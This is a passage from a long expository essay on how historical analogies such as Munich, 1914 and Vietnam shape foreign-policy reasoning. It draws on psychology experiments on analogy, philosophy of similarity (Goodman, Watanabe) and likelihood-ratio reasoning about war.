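In the version with three stories, the experimenters hinted only that one of them might help, without saying which one or how. Students without the hint could reproduce about 33 of the 43 statements in the general's story, slightly more than those with it, so poor memory was not the obstacle. But 12 of the 15 said it had not occurred to them to use any of the stories. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993) described this as a failure to access the story rather than to store it. The groups were small, but a gap between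 20 and 92 percent is much too wide to be due to chance.

Gentner and two colleagues found that the stories people remembered were often not the ones they judged to be good comparisons. Participants read a set of short stories and, about a week later, read a new set and wrote down any earlier story that came to mind. The new stories mostly reminded them of earlier ones with similar characters. When the same participants judged which pairs of stories would support a sound inference, they favoured pairs with the same causal structure.

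Structure also affected how well Gick and Holyoak's students used a story after a hint. In one variant, the general sends small groups down many roads to stage a parade that will impress a dictator. The solution is the same, but the general's problem has little in common with the doctor's. Only 49 percent of the 45 students who read this version solved the doctor's problem, compared with 76 percent of those who read about the attack on the fortress.

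Students who read a source case also thought of fewer other solutions. Those who read about the attack proposed an average of 1.17 other solutions, while students with no story proposed 2.12. About 28 percent of the students without a story thought of protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, but only 2 percent of those who had read about the attack did. In another experiment, ten students read a story in which the general digs a tunnel under the mines. Eight of them suggested something like an operation, which the problem had ruled out, compared with 43 percent of the students in the other groups.

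An official who hears a colleague mention Munich is in roughly the position of a student who has received the hint. The official no longer has to search memory for a case, and may now think of fewer alternatives. But the experimenters knew that the general's story contained a good answer, and nobody can assure a president that Munich does.

### Matching the Gulf War to the Second World War

In the weeks before the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, supporters of the war compared the Iraqi leader Saddam Hussein with Hitler, while opponents warned of another Vietnam. Because the news was already full of both comparisons, Spellman and Holyoak could study how people match the parts of one case to those of another without first needing anyone to recall a case. On 17 and 18 January, just after the war began, they asked 122 students in Los Angeles to suppose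 that Saddam was like Hitler, and then to say who or what in the Second World War corresponded to Iraq, the United States, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and President George H. W. Bush.

Students could reasonably match the United States with itself in World War II, when it supplied much of the Allied equipment, or with Britain, which had opposed Hitler earlier. They could then match Bush with Franklin Roosevelt or Winston Churchill. Spellman and Holyoak expected students to match Bush with the leader of the country they had chosen for the United States, and most did. In a second experiment, during February and March, 76 other students read a short history of the war before doing the same task.

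| Match for Bush | Match for the United States | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roosevelt | United States | 21 | 20 |
| Churchill | Britain | 13 | 24 |
| Roosevelt | Britain | 2 | 5 |
| Churchill | United States | 6 | 1 |
| Share keeping leader and country together | | 81% | 88% |

The students' other matches varied with this choice. In the first experiment, 16 students matched the United States with itself and also found a match for Saudi Arabia, and half of them matched Saudi Arabia with Britain. None of the 7 who had matched the United States with Britain used Britain again, and most suggested France.

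Students in the second experiment read one of four histories, all accurate but with different emphases. Two versions encouraged them to match Bush with one country's leader and the United States with the other country, for instance by stressing Churchill's personal role and America's national one. Even so, 86 percent of the students who read these versions matched Bush and the United States with a leader and his own country. The other two versions focused on either Roosevelt and the United States or Churchill and Britain. Among students who kept leader and country together, 11 of the 12 who read the Roosevelt version matched Bush with Roosevelt, and 11 of the 13 who read the Churchill version matched him with Churchill. The same source case could therefore put the United States in the role of either wartime America or Britain, depending on which true facts a student had just read.

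These figures describe students who knew something about the Second World War. Spellman and Holyoak excluded 80 of the first 122 students from their main analysis, many because the students could not find a match for Bush. A consistent mapping also doesn't show that an analogy is sound. The students had to accept that Saddam was like Hitler, and they could then assign every other role sensibly without asking whether that was true.

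### Analogies outside the laboratory

Psychologists who studied politicians and journalists instead of laboratory participants found much less reliance on surface similarity. In *Constraints Underlying Analogy use in a Real-World Context*, Blanchette and Dunbar (1997) collected a week of coverage from three Montreal newspapers during the 1995 referendum on whether Quebec should leave Canada. They found 234 analogies in 434 articles, and 76.5 percent of these drew on something other than politics, most often religion and magic, sport or family life. The two camps drew on the same fields but never used the same analogy, so when one side spoke of a birth, for example, the other could speak of a divorce.

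In *Constraints on the production and evaluation of analogies*, Blanchette and Dunbar (1998) asked people to produce their own analogies. Participants imagined that they were consultants to a campaign for or against eliminating the government's budget deficit, and had 20 minutes to think of analogies. Together they came up with 262. Of these, 73 percent shared a structure with the deficit problem but had little surface similarity to it, and the other 27 percent used obviously similar material such as household budgets or mortgages.

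Critics replied that the participants might not have remembered anything. Someone arguing against a deficit can invent a suitable comparison on the spot, and the result doesn't show which memories failed to come up. *The Role of Surface Similarity in Analogical Retrieval* (Trench and Minervino, 2014) therefore used popular films that its participants had seen. They had to argue a point by analogy in a situation with the same structure as a scene from one of the films. According to Gentner, 70 percent used the film when the situation also resembled it on the surface, and 30 percent used it when there was no such resemblance. A second experiment, which used participants' memories of their own lives, also found a strong effect of surface similarity.

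The test closest to historical reasoning is in Minervino and Trench (2024), *Surface matches prevail over distant analogs during retrieval*. One of its experiments tested recall of public events that had spread widely online, rather than films. A new story reminded participants of an event more often when it shared people and actions with the event than when it shared only the event's abstract structure.

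The two sets of findings fit together fairly well if we separate deliberate search from involuntary reminding. A campaigner looking for a persuasive comparison has time to choose something familiar, such as divorce, and adjust it until it fits. Blanchette and Dunbar (2001), in *Analogy use in naturalistic settings*, found that the audience, the speaker's goals and the emotions attached to a source all affected the choice. People have less freedom with historical analogies because they need an event that really happened, and a crisis can remind an official of one before anyone starts looking. The film experiments suggest that surface similarity still has a large effect on which specific events people recall, even when they are searching for something persuasive.

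Surface similarities can be useful reminders because, as Gentner points out, situations that look alike often share a structure, and a war over a border will usually have more in common with another border war than with a divorce. People also get better at recalling cases by structure alone as they gain expertise. Experienced diplomats may do so too, but much of the evidence concerns subjects such as mathematics, where learners soon find out whether they were right. A diplomat may wait years to learn whether a comparison was good, or never find out.

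### Jervis on how leaders learn

Experimenters often decide what people have in memory, whereas leaders draw on their own past. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that an event has most influence on people who lived through it, especially early in their adult lives or careers, and on people whose own country it affected badly or well. He thought an event has less influence on people who know about many others, because they have alternatives to draw on.

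Dean Rusk and George Ball fit this account, since in 1965 each argued from a war he had dealt with in his own career. So does the elder President Bush, who had been a navy pilot in the Second World War. The historian William Inboden quotes a letter Bush wrote to his children on 31 December 1990, when the question was whether to fight Iraq, asking how many lives the world might have saved by using force instead of appeasement in the 1930s. Less than two months later, when the Iraqis were starting to retreat and the question was how to stop fighting, Bush wrote in his diary that he did not want "another Vietnam, a sloppy ending".

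In Mumford's summary, Jervis also expected people who came of age during the same upheaval to share an analogy, and armies to think first of the last war they had fought. French planners remembered how forts had helped hold Verdun in 1916, and in the 1930s they built the Maginot Line along the German border. In 1940 the main German attack came through the Ardennes, beyond the line's strongest part. Mumford adds another category, events so notorious that later generations know them too. This category is needed to explain why politicians born after 1945 still talk about the 1938 Munich agreement, which they did not live through.

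Jervis thought people remember what happened much better than why it happened. They tend to repeat policies that preceded a success and avoid those that preceded a disaster, without checking how much the policy contributed. "Britain conceded and then war came" is much easier to remember than the rival explanations of what the concession did. An official who remembers an outcome without its causes has very little structure to map onto the present case, even if they are good at mapping.

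Jervis's evidence is mostly examples, and leaders who cited an event from their youth are easier to find than leaders who lived through an equally dramatic event and ignored it.

### Small states after the world wars

In *Learning, Realism, and Alliances* (1994), later expanded into the book *Crucible of Beliefs*, the political scientist Dan Reiter compared small states that all faced the same choice after each world war, whether to join an alliance or stay neutral. He expected them to keep a policy that had served them well in the last world war and abandon one that had failed. The rival hypothesis came from realism, the school of thought that explains foreign policy by power and danger. It predicted that states would seek allies when they faced a serious threat.

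Reiter's statistical tests strongly supported learning as an explanation. A state's own experience in the war predicted its later policy well, while the level of threat mattered only marginally. The histories of five European countries show how the rule works and where it fails.

| Country | First World War | Between the wars | Second World War | From 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Neutral, invaded | Military pact with France, then neutral from 1936 | Invaded | NATO |
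| Netherlands | Neutral, spared | Neutral | Invaded | NATO |
| Norway | Neutral, spared | Neutral | Invaded | NATO |
| Sweden | Neutral, spared | Neutral | Spared | Outside NATO until 2024 |
| Switzerland | Neutral, spared | Neutral | Spared | Neutral |

Norway and Sweden make the most telling comparison, because both were neutral when Germany invaded Norway in April 1940. In 1948 and 1949 they discussed a Scandinavian defence pact with Denmark, which Sweden wanted to keep separate from the Western powers. The talks failed, and Norway and Denmark, which Germany had also occupied, joined NATO. Belgium fits less well, because it returned to neutrality in 1936 even though Germany had invaded it in 1914 despite its neutrality. Turkey avoided the fighting in the Second World War but then sought an alliance under pressure from the Soviet Union, as realists would expect.

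Geography may also account for part of the pattern. Norway's long Atlantic coast made it valuable to Germany in 1940, and that coast and a border with the Soviet Union left it exposed after 1945. Norway might have joined NATO even if Germany had never invaded. Reiter's measure of threat should capture some of this, but it is hard to quantify how endangered a government felt.

His results are about states, so we cannot tell from them which memories came to a minister's mind. Voters who had lived under occupation could have pushed a government into NATO whatever its ministers remembered. The results do fit Jervis's claim that events matter most to the people whose country went through them, since Sweden and Norway saw the same war and drew different conclusions from it. Sweden's decision to join NATO is harder to explain this way. Sweden applied in May 2022, three months after Russia invaded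 Ukraine, a country outside the alliance, but Sweden's own policy had not failed. The Swedes may have learned from Ukraine's experience instead of their own, or they may have responded to a greater threat.

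## Why can almost any two crises be made to look alike?

Similarities between a past crisis and a present one are easy to find because the person comparing them chooses how generally to describe each. The ultimatum that Austria-Hungary gave Serbia on 23 July 1914 is unique when described in full detail, but a loose enough description of it would fit almost any dispute between states.

Austria-Hungary's ultimatum, which Project Rastko's *The Austro-Hungarian Ultimatum to Serbia* gives in English, is very specific. It accused Serbian officers and officials of arming the men who killed the archduke, and an appendix traced their hand grenades to a Serbian army depot. Serbia had 48 hours to reply to ten demands, including that it dissolve a nationalist society, arrest two named men and let Austro-Hungarian officials take part in the murder inquiry on Serbian soil. Germany had promised to support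 Austria-Hungary, and Russia was Serbia's patron. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*, Austrian officials were counting on Serbia to refuse because they wanted a quick war against it.

| Description of the ultimatum | Cases that fit | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| In July 1914 Austria-Hungary, with German support, gave Serbia, Russia's client, 48 hours to accept ten demands, and hoped for a refusal | One | Most of the detail of that month |
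| A great power with an ally's support gives a smaller neighbour, which has a great-power patron, a short deadline to accept harsh demands | A few, including Germany's demands on Czechoslovakia in 1938 | The names, the murder and the hope for a refusal |
| A strong state threatens a weaker one with force unless it meets certain demands | Very many | The ally, the patron and the deadline |
| One state wants something that another is reluctant to give | Almost every dispute between states | The threat of force and the difference in strength |

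Without the names and the murder, a description of the July 1914 crisis also fits a crisis from nine months earlier. In October 1913 Austria-Hungary, with German support, gave Serbia eight days to pull its troops out of Albania, and Serbia complied. The looser description therefore leaves out whatever made the difference between peace in 1913 and war in 1914. That may have been Austria-Hungary's hope that Serbia would refuse, which appears only in the most detailed description.

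Leaving out the ally and the patron is a more serious omission, because they turned a war over Serbia into a European war. *TWE Remembers* cites the historian Christopher Clark, who pointed out that NATO's demands on Serbia over Kosovo in 1999 went much further than Austria-Hungary's in 1914, as did George W. Bush's demands on the Taliban after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It adds Theodore Roosevelt's demand of Morocco in 1904, after a brigand named Raisuli kidnapped Ion Perdicaris, an American citizen: "Perdicaris alive or Raisuli dead." In these three cases a stronger power threatened a weaker one, and no great powers fought each other over it. Clark's comparison is fair as a measure of how harsh the demands were, but it doesn't help predict whether a crisis will spread.

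If the description also leaves out the threat of force, it no longer concerns war and could describe the quarrel between the United States and Canada over timber exports.

### Similar in what respect?

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates presses the sophist Protagoras to agree that justice is holy. Protagoras grants only that justice and holiness are somewhat alike, since any two things resemble each other in some way, even white and black. But he thinks it unfair to call two things alike because of one small likeness, or unlike because of one small difference.

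The American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued against relying on similarity at all in *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (Goodman, 2020), the French translation of an essay from the early 1970s. He argues that any two things are similar if that means sharing at least one property, and that no two things are if it means sharing every property. Calling things similar is informative only when the speaker has made clear, openly or by context, which respects count. Goodman compares similarity with motion, which also makes sense only within a frame of reference.

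Even when people can see the relevant properties, they weigh them differently. In Goodman's example of luggage at an airport, a bystander may group the bags by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about weight and the passengers care about owner and destination. Likewise, a lawyer interested in sovereignty might group the ultimatum of 1914 with Bush's demands on the Taliban, since both required access for foreign officials. A general concerned with which other countries may join the fighting would separate them, because no great power was ready to fight for the Taliban.

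Saying how two crises are alike therefore restores some content to the comparison, though Goodman notes that the word "similar" then becomes unnecessary. "The present is like 1914 in that alliances could spread a local war" means only that alliances could spread a local war now and could do so then. This helps anyone judging a historical analogy, because historians can check the claim about 1914 and analysts can argue about the claim about the present, whereas "The present is like 1914" gives them nothing definite to check.

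Goodman applies the same reasoning to prediction. He says he can guarantee that the future will be like the past, but not in what way. If a straight line passes through all of a scientist's measurements on a graph, so do many curves, and wherever the next measurement falls, it will lie on a line or curve that also fits the earlier ones. The record of nuclear crises since 1945 has this problem. One reader concludes that leaders step back from the brink, while another concludes that they gamble and have been lucky so far. Every crisis to date fits both readings, but they lead to different predictions about the next one.

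### Sixteen classes of four crises

In the 1960s, the physicist Satosi Watanabe showed that simply counting shared properties cannot measure how alike two crises are, so this natural reply to Goodman fails. A case with only four crises is small enough to check by hand.

A property can be treated as the class of crises that have it. Among the July Crisis of 1914, Munich in 1938, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the Perdicaris affair of 1904, "began with a murder" applies only to 1914, and "ended in a bargain that great powers struck without the small state concerned" applies to 1938 and 1962. Each crisis is either in a given class or out of it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible classes. The table sorts them by size and counts those that contain both 1914 and 1938.

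| Crises in the class | Number of such classes | Containing both 1914 and 1938 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| One | 4 | 0 |
| Two | 6 | 1 |
| Three | 4 | 2 |
| Four | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 4 |

The total is 4 for every other pair as well. A class that contains both members of a pair can include or leave out each of the remaining two crises, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 classes. The July Crisis therefore shares as many classes with the kidnapping of Perdicaris as with Munich. Similarly, for any pair, 4 classes contain the first crisis without the second, and 4 contain the second without the first. If similarity is the number of properties two crises share divided by the number that at least one of them has, it is 4/12, or one third, for every pair. With *n* crises, each pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² classes, so with ten crises each pair shares 256 of the 1,024 classes.

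Watanabe named his result the theorem of the ugly duckling, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because it seems to make an ugly duckling and a swan as similar as two swans. According to the philosopher Ben Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* (2022), this conclusion requires that every possible description correspond to a property and that similarity depend only on how many properties two things share and how many they don't. The count therefore gives "began with a murder" the same weight as "is either the Perdicaris affair or the Cuban missile crisis". The theorem also assumes that the things differ from one another, and the arithmetic above needs a finite number of them. With infinitely many things, any two would share infinitely many properties, so counting shared properties still wouldn't show which pairs are more alike.

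Artificial classes cause trouble for prediction as well as for similarity. Goodman's word "grue" applies to anything that is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined by then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but if we expect emeralds first examined after that date to be grue, we expect them to be blue. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) proved a general theorem that covers both grue and the ugly duckling. A historical version of grue is the class of crises that begin before 2030 and end without nuclear war, or begin later and end with one. Every crisis since 1945 belongs to it, and so would a crisis in 2035 that ended in nuclear war.

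Nobody would use such a class in an argument, and the usual reply is that only some classes correspond to real properties. Blumson (2018), in *Two Conceptions of Similarity*, uses the philosopher David Lewis's distinction between abundant and sparse properties. Abundant properties include every class, however arbitrary. A raven and a writing desk both belong to the class of ravens and writing desks, which does not make them alike. Sparse properties are the few that do make things alike when shared, and philosophers often assume that they are also the ones that matter to causation. Blumson doubts that one set of properties can both make things alike and matter to causation. For someone trying to foresee a war, the properties that matter to causation are more important.

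Restricting the list of properties does not automatically solve the problem. Blumson argues that several well-known restrictions still give every pair the same degree of similarity, and that on one influential account the degree is always zero. He proposes giving more weight to more natural or important properties. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) similarly gives a class more weight when a shorter computer program can generate it. Such a rule would give less weight to "either Perdicaris or Cuba", but "began in summer" is also a simple property and has no obvious connection with war.

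Goodman considered weighting properties by importance and objected that importance changes with context and interest. This is a problem for a philosopher who wants one measure of similarity for all purposes. But an official who wants to know whether a crisis will lead to war has a specific purpose, and can weight properties by their bearing on that outcome.

### How much a shared feature counts

A feature that two crises share supports a prediction of war only if it is more common before wars than in periods that stayed peaceful. The likelihood ratio measures how many times more common it is. As an invented example, suppose historians divide the past into 2,000 periods and find that war followed 100 of them. Someone who knew nothing else about a period would put the chance of war at 5 percent.

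| Invented feature | Before the 100 wars | In the 1,900 peaceful periods | Likelihood ratio | Chance of war when it is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival great powers are building up their forces | 90 (90%) | 1,520 (80%) | 1.125 | 90 of 1,610, about 5.6% |
| A great power has mobilised against another | 40 (40%) | 95 (5%) | 8 | 40 of 135, about 30% |

A commentator who studied only the wars would give the military build-up much more weight than mobilisation, because a build-up preceded nine in ten of them and mobilisation fewer than half. But a build-up raises the estimated chance of war only from 5 percent to about 5.6 percent, because rivals usually build up their forces in peacetime as well, while mobilisation raises it about sixfold. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer for mobilisation, since odds of 1 to 19 multiplied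 by 8 become 8 to 19, or 8 chances in 27.

The absence of a build-up would be more informative than its presence. Only 10 of the 100 wars began without one, compared with 380 of the peaceful periods, so its absence would cut the estimate to about 2.6 percent. The absence of a feature common to nearly all wars can therefore be a good reason for reassurance, even if its presence is a very poor reason for alarm.

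A long list of weak likenesses is weaker evidence than it looks. Ten features, each with a ratio of 1.125, would together raise the estimate to about 15 percent if they were independent, which is half the estimate that mobilisation alone gives. In practice they are rarely independent. Governments that fear each other build up their forces, look for allies and write hostile speeches about one another, so an analyst who lists these as separate parallels with 1914 may be counting one fact several times. Blumson gives a simpler example of the same error, counting the triangularity and the three-sidedness of two shapes as two likenesses.

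The calculation also explains why the ultimatum became weaker evidence as its description became looser. Every case that fits a detailed description also fits a looser one, so loosening a description never lowers the share of wars or of peaceful periods that fit it. Before nearly every war, and in nearly every year of peace, some state has wanted something that another was reluctant to give. The likelihood ratio of that description is therefore close to 1, and if it fits a new crisis, the estimate stays at about 5 percent. But loosening a description does not always weaken it as evidence. Dropping the fact that the victim in 1914 was an archduke probably leaves the ratio almost unchanged and provides more cases to learn from.

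People seem to find two things more alike when few other things have the feature they share. *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (2017) examines this tendency, called the size principle, by comparing people's similarity ratings with lists of the objects' features. The principle is only partly right as a rule for forecasting war, because a rare feature is useful only if it is rarer in peace than before wars. Few crises begin with the murder of an archduke, but with so few examples nobody can say whether such a murder makes war more or less likely.

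Likelihood ratios are hard to estimate because they depend on which past periods an analyst counts. Someone who argues from 1914 alone has no figure for peaceful periods and is treating the features of one war as signs of war. But the same alliances and arms race were present during the Balkan crises of 1909, 1912 and 1913, none of which led to a general war.

### Climbing the ladder of abstraction

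A more general description can be a good one, and the political scientist Giovanni Sartori tried to explain when. In the 1960s his colleagues were starting to compare political systems worldwide, and concepts made for Western states didn't fit many of the new cases. Sartori (1970), in *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*, distinguished a term's extension, the things it applies to, from its intension, the properties a thing needs for the term to apply. To make a term cover more cases honestly, a scholar removes some of the required properties and keeps the rest exact. Mair (2008) describes this as lightening concepts so that they can travel farther.

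Sartori pictured levels of abstraction as a ladder. One of his examples, taken from the sociologist Neil Smelser, is a set of terms for the people who carry out a ruler's decisions. "Civil service" fits only societies with a modern state. "Administration" fits more societies, and "staff" fits nearly all, including those with no formal government. Each term has fewer requirements than the one below it, but a reader can still say what a staff is and what would not count as one.

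Conceptual stretching means applying a term to more cases by blurring its meaning. After Munich, "appeasement" had a fairly definite meaning, in which a state gave an aggressor what it demanded, at a third country's expense, in the hope of avoiding war. When General LeMay compared a blockade of Cuba with Munich in 1962, only the hope of avoiding war was present, since the blockade gave the Soviet Union nothing. He kept the word's disgrace but dropped most of its meaning. A speaker could accurately place Munich and the blockade in a broader category, alternatives to immediate war, but that is far less damning because most diplomacy belongs there too.

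Sartori also tests whether a term has become too abstract by asking what it excludes. His example is "group", which some political theorists used so broadly that everything in politics counted as one. Because such a term always applies, finding that it applies to a particular case is uninformative. "Great-power tension" is nearly as broad. Anyone who lists it as a likeness between 1914 and the present should be able to name a decade without it and say how they can tell.

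A category can also be precise and still mix things that don't belong together. Sartori (1991), in *Comparing and Miscomparing*, called such mixtures "cat-dogs", because no general rule holds for them. Ultimatums may be an example. Some governments send one to get the other side to comply, and others, like Austria-Hungary in July 1914, to create an excuse for war. Advice about whether to give in could be wrong for both kinds if it is based on a mix of them.

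### Fischer's false analogies

Comparisons can go wrong in ways other than being vague. *Historians' Fallacies* (Fischer, 1970) lists eight errors of analogy, mostly with examples from other historians' work.

| Fischer's name | The error | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Insidious analogy | A metaphor brings in a comparison that the writer has not examined | Revolutions "break out", as if they were prisoners |
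| Perfect analogy | A partial likeness turns into identity | Leopold von Ranke on the Franco-Prussian War: "We are fighting against Louis XIV" |
| False analogy | The feature is not the same in both cases | Social change in the American War of Independence and in the First World War, which were different kinds of war |
| Absurd analogy | The shared feature has no bearing on the conclusion | A schoolmaster's warning that two hot baths a week would make a boy like the later Romans |
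| Multiple analogy | Extra comparisons slip into the argument | London is the heart of England and a swollen heart means disease, so London's growth is a bad sign |
| Holistic analogy | One part of history becomes a model for the whole | Arnold Toynbee's *A Study of History* |
| Proof by analogy | The comparison takes the place of evidence | Stanley Elkins's use of Nazi concentration camps to explain the personalities of American slaves |
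| Prediction by analogy | Nobody can test the conclusion, because it lies in the future | Forecasts of what the space programme would do to American society, based on the railways |

The absurd analogy is the closest to the problem of the July ultimatum. Fischer compares a red rubber ball with a red apple. Both are round, smooth and shiny, and the apple looks pretty in a Christmas stocking, so the ball probably will too. The apple is also good to eat, but it would be foolish to infer from the same likenesses that the ball is. The two inferences differ only in how the likenesses bear on the conclusion. Fischer calls the requirement that they bear on it the rule of relevance. In the terms of the previous calculation, the ball's redness has a likelihood ratio near 1 for being edible.

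Fischer's discussion of the perfect analogy shows how easily a critic who lists the differences that weaken one comparison can neglect them in another. In 1968 Arno Mayer, a historian who opposed the Vietnam War, listed many differences between Vietnam and Munich. He then proposed that Americans look instead to the Greek civil war of the 1940s, in which the United States had helped a government fight communist guerrillas. Fischer thought Mayer's objection to Munich was sound. But Mayer admitted that Vietnam and Greece differed in some ways without saying how, though Fischer could immediately list several differences, including the much smaller scale of American help to Greece.

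Fischer argues against prediction by analogy because no one can tell a true analogy from a false one until the outcome is known. He thinks no one can even assign a probability, since an untested analogy gives no way to calculate one. This goes too far if it means that past cases cannot inform a forecast. Fischer himself accepts forecasts that extend past trends, and "if, then" statements that historians have tested against past events. A likelihood ratio based on many wars and many years of peace is the same kind of knowledge. His objection does hold for a single untested comparison, and most analogies that politicians use are of this type.

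### How a vague analogy escapes refutation

Suppose a commentator says that the world is "like 1914" but gives no date, mechanism or probability. If a great war begins within five years, the commentator was right. If it doesn't, the commentator can say that the danger is still growing or that leaders heeded the warning. If only a regional war follows, the commentator can compare it to the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913 and say that the great war is still to come. Even after a long peace, the commentator could say that the comparison had only ever been about mood.

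Fischer compares predictions that fit any outcome with a mock weather forecast by Mark Twain, which promised "probable nor'east to sou'west winds" along with rain, snow, hail and drought. The forecast could not be wrong, so it was no use to a farmer. An analogy that fits every outcome equally well is useless for the same reason. Its likelihood ratio is 1, which means it gives no grounds for expecting one outcome over another.

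An analogy sometimes helps to prevent the event it predicted, so people are tempted to defend a failed prediction by saying it did. Kennedy may have been more careful in 1962 because he had read about 1914. But commentators who want credit for this have to say beforehand what leaders would do if they heeded the warning and what they would do if they ignored it. Similarly, History News Network's *One of These Things Is Just Like the Other* argues that people who invoke appeasement rely on a detailed account of what caused Nazi aggression, and need to show that the same causes are at work in the present crisis.

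### If every crisis is unique

Writing about Vietnam, Fischer found nothing in anybody's past that was "more than incidentally and superficially similar", though he allowed that limited analogies might suggest policies worth considering. He comes near the view, which bad comparisons can encourage, that every event is unique and people can learn nothing from the past about the next one.

Every event is unique when described in full detail, and so is every hospital patient. Doctors treat patients by what they have in common with others, and historians who write of "wars" and "alliances" do something similar. Sartori adds that identical things would raise no problem of comparison, so differences alone cannot rule a comparison out. According to AcaWiki's *Comparing and Miscomparing*, a summary of his 1991 article, he answers people who think that differences of context make comparison impossible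 by asking "comparable in what respect?" Goodman asks the same question of people who find likenesses everywhere.

An official who rejected all lessons from the past would struggle to justify any policy, because even the expectation that a government will resist an invasion comes from what other governments have done. People who say they use no analogies usually rely on several they haven't examined.

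The uniqueness objection is stronger in a narrower form. A crisis can change the ones that come after it, because later leaders know how it ended. Leaders after 1914 knew the outcome of the July crisis, which the leaders in July 1914 could not know. Technology also removes conditions that earlier lessons depended on, and Fischer thought that in nuclear policy "nothing is quite as lethal as a faulty prenuclear analogy". Both arguments point to particular differences that could alter the outcome, so they give reason to doubt a particular lesson from 1914 but not every lesson.

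The more precisely we describe a crisis, the fewer similar cases we have to learn from. Suppose, again with invented figures, that historians have records of 200 crises and that any given condition holds in half of them. Requiring one condition leaves 100 crises, and requiring five independent conditions leaves about six. If three of those six ended in war, the underlying rate of war in such crises could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 88 percent, by the usual statistical standard. Using all 200 would narrow the range to a few points on either side of the estimate, but many of those crises would have little in common with the current one.

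The July ultimatum suggests how general a description should be. A description that keeps the ally, the patron, the deadline and the harsh demands fits October 1913, July 1914 and September 1938. Those crises ended, respectively, in compliance, a world war and a settlement that lasted six months. Three cases are far too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs, but they suggest that anyone who receives such an ultimatum should ask whether the government that sent it wants its demands met.

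## What makes one analogy stronger than another?

Critics can check a precise description of two crises, but the similarities it describes may still be poor evidence for the conclusion. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several tests of how well similarities support a conclusion, and these are easiest to compare when applied to the same argument. A common argument about trade works well because it is short and concerns a single cause.

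### Close trade in 1913 and now

The argument has three steps:

1. The great powers of Europe traded heavily with one another before 1914 and went to war anyway.
2. The United States and China trade heavily with each other.
3. So trade will not prevent a war between the United States and China.

Mulligan (2026), in *The Fraying Bonds of Peace*, observes that politicians, diplomats and scholars have used the years before 1914 as a guide to what may replace the post-Cold War order. People usually bring up trade in that period to answer the hope that commerce keeps countries at peace. The British writer Norman Angell argued that trading partners would lose their trade if they went to war, which gave them a reason to avoid it. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in an essay on E-International Relations, thought war between America and China unlikely partly because the Chinese "make too much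 of our stuff".

*Trading on Preconceptions* (Gartzke and Lupu 2012) measures how much one country depends on another by the partner's share of its total imports and exports. The table compares the paper's figures for 1913 with the same measure for 2024, calculated from US Census Bureau and Chinese customs data on goods trade.

| Trading relationship | Partner's share of total trade |
|---|---|
| Russia with Germany, 1913 | 45% |
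| Germany with Russia, 1913 | 13% |
| Average among Russia and the main Western powers, 1913 | 10.3% |
| Average among the Eastern powers, 1913 | 5% |
| United States with China, 2024 | about 11% |
| China with United States, 2024 | about 11% |

By this measure, the United States and China depended on each other in 2024 about as much as the average pair of the best-connected powers did in 1913. But as a share of the whole economy, American dependence on China was smaller than German dependence on Russia before the war. Goods trade with China equaled about 2 percent of American output. Germany's total trade equaled about 38 percent of its output, so its trade with Russia equaled roughly 5 percent. American trade with China fell sharply in 2025, after the two governments raised tariffs on each other.

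The first two steps of the argument are therefore roughly true, though the similarity is weakening. The tests give different results on whether the third step follows.

### Counting likenesses and differences

Mill's view that every relevant likeness makes the conclusion somewhat more probable still appears in logic textbooks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists eight guidelines from these textbooks. An analogy is stronger if the two cases share more features, if they differ in fewer, if we know more about both, and if other analogies support the same conclusion. It is also stronger if it concerns causes, or structure rather than appearances, and if its conclusion is modest. The likenesses and differences must also be relevant to the conclusion.

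The strength of an analogy depends mostly on whether the similarities are relevant to the conclusion, as an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein shows. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans follows the same three logical rules as "has the same length as" among lines. Everything has the relation to itself, the relation holds in both directions, and if A has it to B and B has it to C, then A has it to C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody should expect lines of the same length to do so. If every similarity counted in an analogy's favour, this inference would have some support.

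The textbook guidelines can also conflict, so two people can each apply one correctly and still disagree about an analogy. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have living creatures, because they orbit the sun as the Earth does, turn on their axes and in some cases have moons. The philosopher Susan Stebbing thought the argument had some force because its conclusion was so modest. Mill seems to have rejected it because people knew so little about the planets.

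Similarly, a supporter of the trade argument can list heavy trade, foreign investment, rival navies and disputed territory as similarities, and an opponent can list nuclear weapons, the number of great powers and the distance between the two countries as differences. Neither list settles how strong the analogy is, for the reasons Goodman gave. The guideline about modest conclusions is more helpful, because 1914 supports "trade may fail to prevent a war" much better than "trade will not prevent a war".

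### Hesse's causal condition

The logician George Hayward Joyce, whom Norton quotes in *The Material Theory of Induction*, wrote in 1936 that the value of an analogy depends altogether on a causal connection between the shared feature and the inferred one. Hesse made this idea the centre of her account of scientific analogies thirty years later. As Bartha lists them, she set three requirements:

1. The two cases must share some observable features.
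2. The features in the source must be causally related "in some acceptable scientific sense".
3. No essential feature or causal relation of the source may be known to be missing from the target.

Hesse's standard example of an essential difference comes from the theory of heat. Heat flows from hot places to cold ones much as a fluid flows, and physicists used the comparison successfully for decades. Then they found that work can turn into heat, so the amount of heat, unlike the amount of a fluid, is not constant. Conservation was central to the theory of fluids, so she thought the analogy was no longer acceptable.

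Each requirement has counterexamples. Mathematicians reason well by analogy about things with no observable features. Franklin predicted that pointed metal would attract lightning without knowing any causal link between that property and the twelve similarities he had listed for lightning and electricity. He relied on the properties having always occurred together. Which features are essential also depends on the conclusion. A box differs from a rectangle in having a third dimension, which matters for some inferences about boxes and not for others.

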